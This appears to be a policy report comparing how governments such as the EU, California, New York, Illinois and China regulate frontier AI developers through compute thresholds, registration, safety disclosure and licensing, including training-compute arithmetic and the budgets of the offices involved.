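# Why some governments adopt compute-reporting, registration and licensing rules for frontier AI and others do not

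## What reporting, registration and licensing rules require

A frontier AI model is one of the largest general-purpose models of its day, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies train these models and sell much the same product in many countries, but their legal duties differ from place to place. In New York, a large developer must register with a state office by 1 January 2027. In California, it must publish documents about safety. The United Kingdom requires neither, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists only a non-statutory code there.

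The rules in question fall under five headings.

| Instrument | Who acts | What the government receives | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | The developer, or the owner of the computers | Notice of large training runs, or of the computing clusters that can carry them out | No |
| Registration of a developer | The company, once, with renewals | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | No, provided the company files |
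| Registration of a model | The company, for each model | An entry on an official list of models | No |
| Safety disclosure | The developer | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports | Not through the filing itself |
| Licensing | The developer applies and an agency decides | An application, usually with evidence of safety | Yes |

Compute reporting gives officials early notice of who is using a great deal of computing power, or "compute". The United States had such a duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article broadly in favour of such rules, describes the regulation that the Commerce Department proposed to implement the order. Developers would have had to report current and planned training of the largest models, the results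 of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and their safety measures, but they would not have needed anyone's consent.

Governments can also require reports from cloud providers, which already count chip-hours to bill their customers. Officials could then check the developer's figures against the provider's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes such reports among its policy options. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all three relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

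Registering a developer yields much less information. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and three contact persons, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. This requirement is not a licence, though it is easily mistaken for one, because a complete and truthful filing is enough and that section gives the office no power to examine the model and refuse permission.

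Under model registration, a company with four large models files four times, and officials get a list of models instead of a list of firms. The EU also requires developers to notify the European Commission about each model separately, but this duty is in substance compute reporting. According to the news site PPC Land, the developer states how much compute it estimates for the model and how it reached that figure.

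Safety disclosure rules require far more documentation. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), is typical. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state doesn't approve any of this in advance, but a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a comparison of the main laws by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. EU officials have stronger powers. Since August 2026, they can require a developer to reduce a risk or even recall a model from the market, according to European Commission guidelines (2025).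 Unlike a licence, a recall applies only after release, but a developer that expects one may well hold a model back.

Only licensing makes a developer wait for an official's decision before releasing a model. None of the four jurisdictions in METR's comparison (California, New York, Illinois and the EU) requires this. The detailed schemes for licensing above a compute threshold come from bills and treaty drafts. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in the US in 2024, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for models with more. Some treaty drafts would also ban training above a second, higher threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two of those four would require a licence or monitoring for training above 10^25 operations and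 ban training above 10^27.

### Counting training compute

Most of these duties apply once a model's training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois law are ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

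For the usual kind of language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers that it chooses before training begins:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text from which the model learns). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The pass back through the model, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations. The formula suits "dense" models, in which the model uses every parameter for every token.

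Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the amount of text that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives for leading models of the time. Then

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. If the company has no larger model, it must notify the European Commission but has no obligations under the three states' frontier laws. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

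A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. In the European Commission's example, a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common AI chip, at half their peak speed used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate within 30%, and it asks developers to document their assumptions. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a 30% margin gives a range from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which does not change its legal position. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side of the EU's threshold.

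Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which training counts. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train the model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts shape its parameters. California's SB 53 counts this later training along with the original run, and so does New York's law, according to the National Law Review. If pretraining takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 3 × 10^25, pretraining alone stays below the 10^26 threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 brings the developer under both laws.

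The European Commission's count is broader. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the resulting data are public. The count excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Under EU rules, a second company that does the later training will normally become the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In the example, 3 × 10^25 is 37.5% of 8 × 10^25, so the second company would normally become the provider.

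### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

Legislators who worry about catastrophic harm want to regulate the models that could cause it. Nobody can measure a model's potential for such harm directly before the model exists, so the rules use compute as a proxy. Researchers have found that error rates fall predictably as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws, and a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that compute predicts particular abilities much less smoothly than error.

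The case for compute thresholds is mostly that they are easier to administer than capability tests. A developer has to plan its chips and budget in advance, so it knows before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. Afterwards, an outsider could check its bills and records of chip-hours. Capability tests can be run only once the model exists. Testers use different methods and reach different results, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that there is none.

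A high compute threshold also covers few firms. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. The number covered rises quickly as the threshold falls. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds* was published.

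Critics of fixed compute thresholds first point to efficiency gains. By one estimate, better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The standard reply is to revise the threshold. The European Commission can do so itself, but in California the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the legislature would have to pass them. Another reply is that leading developers have so far used efficiency gains to train larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold still covers the leaders, though it misses followers that match last year's abilities with less compute. The California legislature acknowledged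 this gap in its findings, writing that models behind the frontier might one day need separate legislation.

Developers can deliberately use that gap through distillation, in which they train a large model and then use its output to teach a small one. The small model picks up much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, its compute total need not include the compute used to train the large model. Lawmakers can write rules that cover distilled models. The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The amended law's definition, as given by the National Law Review, is based on the 10^26 compute threshold. The EU instead gives its AI Office discretion to include a model below its threshold or exempt one above it, according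 to METR.

Inference, the running of a finished model, is a harder problem. Many models do better if they run for longer, either by producing several answers and choosing among them or by working through a long chain of reasoning. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute on each answer. Caputo argued in 2025 that companies were turning to such methods because the returns from pretraining were falling, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. Every threshold in Ansari's comparison counts only training compute. This captures part of the shift, since teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning is itself training, and the Californian, New York and EU totals all include it. It leaves out the compute consumed when people use the model afterwards. Ansari proposes keeping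 the threshold as a pre-screen and writing separate rules for deployed systems, which seems right but incomplete, because the pre-screen cannot refer models it misses for further review.

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), Frazier and Reddie object to judging a model by its size, arguing that a modest model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory. This is convincing for biased or unreliable decisions, which a compute threshold is the wrong tool to address. But the state laws target catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

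Compute thresholds can miss small models that could contribute to harm on that scale. When researchers directed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Executive Order 14110 addressed this problem by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

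Frazier and Reddie nonetheless accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, similarly argues that if legislators use compute thresholds at all, they should use them as a first filter that is easy to apply. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what governments should require for models above the threshold. A light duty, such as filing a form, does little harm if it is applied to a harmless model, but a licensing requirement could delay or block that model's release.

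### Why some laws add a revenue test

How much compute a company used once also indicated how much money it had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, which is more than any university department spends. But the price of compute is falling, and smaller firms will eventually be able to afford 10^26 FLOP, so some legislators have added a financial test.

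California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute also cost more than $100 million. The first version of New York's law also used compute spending, but lawmakers agreed to replace that test with $500 million in revenue to match California's SB 53, the legal news site Mondaq reported. Spending rises with the size of the training run, so it adds little to the compute count. Revenue shows whether the company can afford lawyers and a safety staff. In SB 53, California's legislature said it aimed to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

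The revenue threshold covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Its weakness is that a model is as risky in the hands of a start-up as in those of a giant. California and New York partly address this by applying some duties to developers below the threshold. A laboratory that earns $50 million a year and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a basic report with the model and report serious incidents. Neither state requires it to have a safety framework, and New York does not require it to register.

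## Which governments have adopted which rules

As of December 2026, five of the eleven governments in the table below have adopted binding duties for AI developers that start at a compute threshold: the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois. The US federal government had such a duty until January 2025 and now relies on voluntary arrangements. China requires companies to register AI services offered to the public, however much compute went into them. The UK, Japan, Canada and India have none of these rules.

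A rule counts as adopted once a body with the power to make it has enacted or issued it, even if it is not yet in force. New York and Illinois therefore count, although their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Bills that never passed and promises that companies are free to withdraw do not count.

| Government | Instrument | Trigger | Receiving body | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: notice of each model, safety duties | 10^25 FLOP, or designation below it | European Commission (AI Office) | Enacted June 2024; duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
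| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services: security assessment and filing | Public service that could influence opinion; no compute figure | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act: safety disclosure | 10^26 FLOP and further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| California | SB 53: safety disclosure | 10^26 FLOP; for most duties also $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
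| New York | RAISE Act: registration of developers, safety disclosure | As in California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315: registration of developers, safety disclosure, audits | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Signed 6 July 2026; registration from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
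| US federal, 2023 to January 2025 | Executive Order 14110: compute reporting | 10^26 operations, 10^23 for biological models; large computing clusters | Department of Commerce | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US federal, now | Executive order: access to models before release | No compute figure; the director of the National Security Agency decides | Federal government | Issued June 2026; voluntary |
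| UK | Non-statutory code | None | None by law | No statute |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act: general duty to cooperate, no penalties | None | None for frontier filings | In force since 2025 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (bill) | "High-impact" systems; no compute figure | A federal minister | Lapsed January 2025 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | None | None by law | Voluntary; November 2025 |

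The last four rows are less certain than the others because they report that a law is missing, which no document proves. Michigan and Massachusetts had similar bills pending in June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European rules cover many more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from that list that California's and New York's laws would in practice reach only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a report by a payments news site, names Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that must register in New York, and public estimates of training compute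 exist only for some models. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is also likely to rise quickly, with projections cited by Mondaq of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Cases that are hard to classify

California has safety disclosure rules but no registration requirement. Developers send risk summaries and incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA contains no duty to join a list, file a statement of ownership or pay a fee. The office will learn the names of the companies that file, but it has no register to help it notice one that doesn't.

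New York and Illinois have both reporting and registration rules. In each state, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like New York's law, gives the agency no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so neither state licenses developers. Developers must renew their statements every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. News coverage of the Illinois law has concentrated on its audits, so the registration requirement is easy to miss.

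New York has opened its registration portal. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to tell officials how much compute it used. The compute threshold only determines which developers have duties. The public report on a new model must include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but compute is not on the list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or in the other two laws. New York and Illinois could add a compute figure to their registration forms, since both let the agency decide what else the statement must contain. The EU is currently the clearest case of compute reporting in force.

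The EU's notification duty partly resembles model registration, because the Commission publishes a list of the models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, it may argue that its model does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to catch.

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the American state laws more closely than the European law. Its implementing decree uses the 10^26 threshold, and developers whose models exceed it must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the ministry. Because the Act requires safety disclosure at the national level, it counts against explanations that treat such laws as peculiar to American states.

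China's rule depends on public use rather than training compute, so it can cover a small model behind a popular chatbot but not a huge model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. China is therefore an adopter if the outcome to be explained is "any official list of AI products", but not if it is "duties above a compute threshold", even though its government intervenes in AI services more than most. The first definition obscures what is distinctive about frontier rules, so it is better to treat China as a separate case and say so whenever an explanation depends on it.

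It seems right to count the US federal government as having adopted compute reporting under Executive Order 14110 and then repealed it. According to the Biden administration, the Commerce Department used the order to demand reports from companies. But the department had not finished its reporting regulation when the order was revoked, so a count limited to final regulations would exclude this case.

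### Whether any government licenses frontier models

No government in the table uses a model's compute or capabilities as grounds for requiring developers to get permission to train it. None has a general requirement for permission to release a model because it is a frontier model. Several governments have, however, controlled particular releases in other ways.

In practice, companies in China wait for the regulator to accept their filing before they launch a chatbot to the public, so the filing works much like a licence for these products. The requirement does not apply to training, and a company that offers nothing to the Chinese public does not need to file.

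In March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to obtain the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory's legal force was doubtful because it was not a statute or regulation. Two weeks later, the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement.

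In spring 2026, the US federal government considered reviewing AI models before their release. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made participation voluntary. But CSIS also reports that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable. The directive was stricter than most licensing schemes for the users it shut out, but it isn't licensing in the sense used here, because it applied to two named models and did not require other developers to seek approval.

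The EU comes closest to a general checkpoint before release. According to METR, developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the AI Act, must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they place the model on the market. They do not have to wait for a reply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code as letting the developer decide whether the risks are acceptable and requiring it to hold the model back if they are not.

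### How a few cases can test an explanation

With eleven governments, one of which changed course, nobody can estimate the effect of each possible cause with any precision. Comparing them can still rule out some explanations, provided their predictions are clear.

Having a frontier developer at home is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to adopt a rule. Illinois adopted a law although none of the leading developers has its headquarters there, and the UK has no law although Google DeepMind is based in London. Other explanations can be tested the same way. A factor is not necessary if any government without it has adopted a rule, and not sufficient if any government with it has not.

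Most explanations of adoption claim only that a factor makes adoption more likely, so a single counterexample does not refute them. Whoever offers such an explanation still has to say what else affected the outcome in that case, and an explanation that needs a separate reason for every counterexample explains little.

Whether a government adopts a rule, whether it keeps the rule and how strict the rule is are also separate outcomes. A theory that explains adoption may not explain why governments keep rules, and the US federal government adopted one but did not keep it. Strictness varies even among states that have adopted rules. Illinois requires an independent audit every year, while California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it, so a factor that all three states share cannot explain the difference.

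Paired comparisons help because they hold many things constant. A researcher picks two cases that are alike in almost everything except the outcome, then looks for the cause among the few other differences. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference.

The best available comparison is between California in 2024 and California in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and largely the same companies were based in the state in both years. The party in power, the governor's identity and the presence of a large AI industry therefore cannot explain the change by themselves. The content of the bills could explain it, since SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. But when Newsom signed SB 53,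 an expert group he appointed had also published its report, in June 2025, and the federal reporting rule was no longer in place.

A second comparison is the federal government before and after January 2025. The Commerce Department kept its legal powers and the technology did not change suddenly, so having an agency able to run a reporting rule was not enough to keep the rule. The comparison is much less useful for identifying the decisive cause, because a new president brought a different party, different advisers and a stronger emphasis on winning a race with China, all on the same day. The events of 2026 help slightly, because they took place under one president. After Mythos, the administration that had revoked the reporting rule considered a compulsory review and settled on a voluntary one.

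The EU and the UK are less closely matched. Both are wealthy and worried early about advanced AI. The UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 but did not adopt a binding rule, which suggests that official concern about the risks is not enough to produce one. But the EU was already negotiating a general AI law when ChatGPT appeared and could add a chapter on large models, whereas the UK would have had to start a new bill. The two also differ in market size and in how much AI development they host, so comparing them is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for supporting one.

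### Limits of the comparison

The adopters did not decide independently. All three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and Mondaq describes California's law as a model for the Illinois one. If Illinois largely copied California, its law is weaker evidence about what caused California to act than an independent decision would be. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

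Whether New York or California adopted its rules first depends on which date one counts as adoption. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. But New York's governor did not sign until December, and the amendment she negotiated replaced the bill's original thresholds with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

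Official reasons are also weak evidence. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law focused on the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and reserves most of its duties for large companies. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions partly meets his objection, but it is still hard to believe that the objection decided the veto. Where possible, an explanation should rest on what changed between a failed bill and a successful one, and only secondarily on politicians' stated reasons.

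### Statistical studies

There appears to be no statistical study of what predicts whether a country or US state adopts these rules. Existing systematic work compares what the rules contain. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed more than 40 regulatory documents to help companies comply with them, and their list of US state laws does not include SB 53 or the RAISE Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois, all of which adopted a law. CSIS includes a failed bill, SB 1047, and two pending ones, but leaves out governments that never considered a frontier bill. A sample without such governments can't show why most places have none of these rules.

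Studies of AI legislation in general would not fill the gap, because US states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, and a count of them would be a poor measure of interest in frontier models.

A study of the 50 states would also struggle with the numbers. Only three have adopted such a law, and all three had a Democratic governor and legislature when they did so. Roughly 15 states fit that description. If three states out of 50 adopted at random, the chance that all three would come from those 15 is

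(15 × 14 × 13) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 2.3%.

Party control looks significant by the usual standards. But the three adopters are also among the six most populous states, which would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Of those six, the three that adopted are exactly the ones under unified Democratic control, which suggests that size and party matter together. However, this pattern was found after the event and rests on three adopters, and other traits of large Democratic states would fit equally well. The pending bills offer a better test. If Massachusetts, which ranks around sixteenth in population, passed its bill, that would show that a large population is not necessary. A law passed in Michigan under the divided government of 2025 and 2026 would show that unified Democratic control is not necessary.

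## What a reporting office costs and who pays for it

One explanation for why only some governments adopt these rules is that they cost money to run. An office has to receive the filings, read them and pursue companies that don't file. The filings may describe dangerous capabilities and weak defences, so the office needs secure systems to store them. Its staff should also understand what they read, and the companies that build frontier models compete for the same specialists. On this argument, whether a government adopts reporting or registration rules depends on whether it can afford such an office.

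California and New York have published budget papers that put figures on these needs.

### California's three agencies

As SB 53 stood in August 2025, developers would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who heads California's Department of Justice. The department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The money would pay for outside consultants and eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not cover the cost from its existing budget and would need a new appropriation.

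On 5 September, the Assembly amended the bill to send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The office was a plausible place to send reports of AI incidents because it coordinates the state's response to major disasters and houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, through which state bodies share information about cyber threats.

California legislators passed SB 53 without an official estimate of what the office receiving its reports would cost. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the Senate's final vote, names the emergency office as the recipient but repeats the Department of Justice's old cost figures and gives none for the emergency office. The governor's administration later attributed the gap to late amendments.

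The governor's proposed budget for 2026-27 would give California's emergency office two posts and $618,000 a year for its frontier AI work, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office must set up one channel for incident reports and another for confidential risk summaries. This work would take up about 0.1% of the office's 1,914 posts and 0.02% of its roughly $3 billion budget.

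| Body | Task under the frontier law | Posts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | 2 | $618,000 a year |
| California Department of Justice | Enforces the law | 8 | $2.2 million in 2026-27, then $2.1 million a year |
| California Department of Technology | Reviews the law's definitions every year | 1 | $360,000 once, plus one manager's salary |
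| New York's DIGIT | Registers developers, receives reports, writes rules; also has wider duties in digital safety | First full-time hire in September 2026 | $10.4 million in 2026-27 |

The Department of Justice still asked for eight posts, although the reports now go elsewhere and the final law doesn't require audits. Presumably most of its original estimate was for investigations and lawsuits, which remain the Attorney General's job. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* puts the department's request at $4.3 million, which appears to be the total for the first two years, and the cost of consultants at around $250,000 a year.

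California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, still make sense. According to an April hearing agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026), the department told legislators it would miss its first deadline, 1 January 2027, without a permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary help.

The three requests add up to about $3.2 million in the first year and $2.7 million a year afterwards, excluding the manager's salary. Enforcement accounts for more than three quarters of the running cost. These are the governor's proposals. In March, committee staff recommended approving the technology department's request but holding the other two open, so the enacted sums may differ.

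The timing also counts against the argument from cost, because California imposed the duty before working out how to staff it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the start of the budget year for which the agencies requested this money.

### New York's office inside the financial regulator

New York gave the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and virtual-currency companies. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley. In the local news report *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), state officials said the choice built on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries.

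The department already had some experience recruiting for an unfamiliar technology and taking in confidential filings. Kaitlin Asrow (2026), its acting superintendent, testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that she had previously tripled the size of its virtual-currency team. She also described DFS Connect, an online portal where insurers file documents and renew licences.

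Governor Kathy Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT in 2026-27. The legislature cut this to $10.4 million, about 2% of the department's operating budget of roughly $506 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. It left DIGIT's duties under the RAISE Act in place, which suggests legislators did not see the office's funding and duties as closely tied.

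The $10.4 million is only a rough measure of what the RAISE Act costs. It is probably too high, because Asrow described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety and technology in general. But it may also leave out the pay of other staff in the department, the state's IT office and its homeland security division who have helped to implement the Act.

DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, the local radio station WRFA reported. That was nine months after she signed the Act and a little over three months before it takes effect. More staff were due to join in the following months. The registration portal opened in November, and large developers must use it by 1 January 2027. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a developer that failed to register, according to The Paypers.

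New York and California both adopted their rules before they had the capacity to run them, so a government does not need a working office before it adopts such a rule.

### Taxpayers or developers

California proposes to fund most of this work from its General Fund, which is ordinary tax revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, notes in the March agenda that the state typically sets fees to cover the full cost of regulating an industry. SB 53, however, has no such fee.

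New York charges each large developer an assessment to cover its share of the office's costs. The state can use its register of developers to identify whom to bill. The register will be short, because companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

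Suppose that DIGIT recovered its whole budget from registered developers in equal shares. With n developers, each would pay

assessment = $10.4 million / n.

If five developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $2.1 million. With ten developers, each would pay $1.04 million, and with fifteen, about $0.7 million. In the ten-developer case, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay about 0.2% of its revenue, and a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay about 0.005%. The real shares could be unequal, and they should be lower if developers pay only for DIGIT's work on frontier AI.

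When only a few developers share the bill, each owes much more if one leaves. If one of five left, the other four would each owe $2.6 million instead of $2.1 million. California's firearms regulator has a different problem because its fund depends on a fee per sale. Revenue from its main fee reached just over $43 million in 2020-21, when gun sales were high, then settled at around $32 million while spending rose. The fund is now close to insolvency, and the governor has proposed moving $8 million a year of its costs to the General Fund. New York avoids this problem by dividing its costs among developers, so they bear the risk that the bill will rise.

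Assessments can't pay for the office's first months, because it has to exist before it can bill anyone. New York's legislature funded DIGIT well before the first developer could register. But a government that can put up a few million dollars first can recover much of it later, so a tight budget is a weak reason not to have a register. It is a stronger reason for a small country if developers could leave its market without losing much revenue.

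### How costs grow with the number of models

California's requests suggest that the cost of building the system gives a government little reason to hesitate. The clearly one-off items are the technology department's $360,000 and the roughly $100,000 by which the Department of Justice's request falls after the first year. Together they are less than a fifth of the annual running cost.

Government IT projects often overrun, including one at California's emergency office. In 2018-19, the office expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. A portal for perhaps a dozen companies is much simpler to build than a system that has to connect around 450 dispatch centres and handle more than 25 million calls a year, although the portal has to be at least as secure.

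Running costs could rise as more models cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 (both 90% intervals). The 10^26 forecast is broadly in line with the projections that Mondaq cites.

This growth matters most in the EU, where developers notify the Commission about each model. Epoch AI's list from May 2026 had around 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast implies roughly six to seventeen times as many by the end of 2028. The Commission could limit the number by raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

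A growing number of models would create less extra work for the American states because much of their paperwork is organised by company. Under California's default schedule, a large developer sends the emergency office a risk summary every three months. Ten developers would send 40 summaries a year whether they had two models each or twenty, though the summaries might get longer. Developers publish reports about new models on their own websites, so the office does not have to process each one.

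Incident reports are harder to budget for. The emergency office has to review developers' reports, and members of the public can file reports too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. They include how incident reports are sorted among the early design choices that will shape how California manages these risks. Two employees can easily log 40 summaries a year, but they could fall badly behind if a widely used model failed in public and thousands of people filed reports.

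### Money and expertise

Finding people able to do the work is a more serious difficulty than funding their posts, and legal scholars and computer scientists raised it before any of the state laws passed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in the United States. It argues that advocates had paid too little attention to whether government could carry them out. It also argues that all four proposals leave open which agency should coordinate and enforce the rules, how to keep their scope from expanding too far, and which standards to apply when experts disagree on how to measure qualities such as safety.

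The state laws have resolved some of this. They name the agencies, although California divides the work among three, and their compute threshold and revenue test mean that few companies count as large developers. There are still no agreed standards, which matters more for some instruments than for others. An official can tell whether a registration form is complete without any theory of AI safety, but judging whether a safety framework is adequate takes technical knowledge and something to compare the framework with. A licensing agency would need both before it could decide any application.

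California has limited its need for in-house expertise by leaving most of the technical work to the companies. Singer and colleagues describe the law as trusting developers, "which hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own safety practices, while public bodies verify their claims. The state may not be able to verify much with the staff it has requested. The eight posts in the Department of Justice's original estimate did not include an AI researcher. The Department of Technology would have one manager and some temporary help to assess the risks that frontier models pose to the whole state.

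Governments can hire specialists, but they recruit from the same small group as the companies. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at the University of Oxford, has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI. Three moves are only anecdotal evidence, but Chen's shows that a state office can attract someone who knows the subject.

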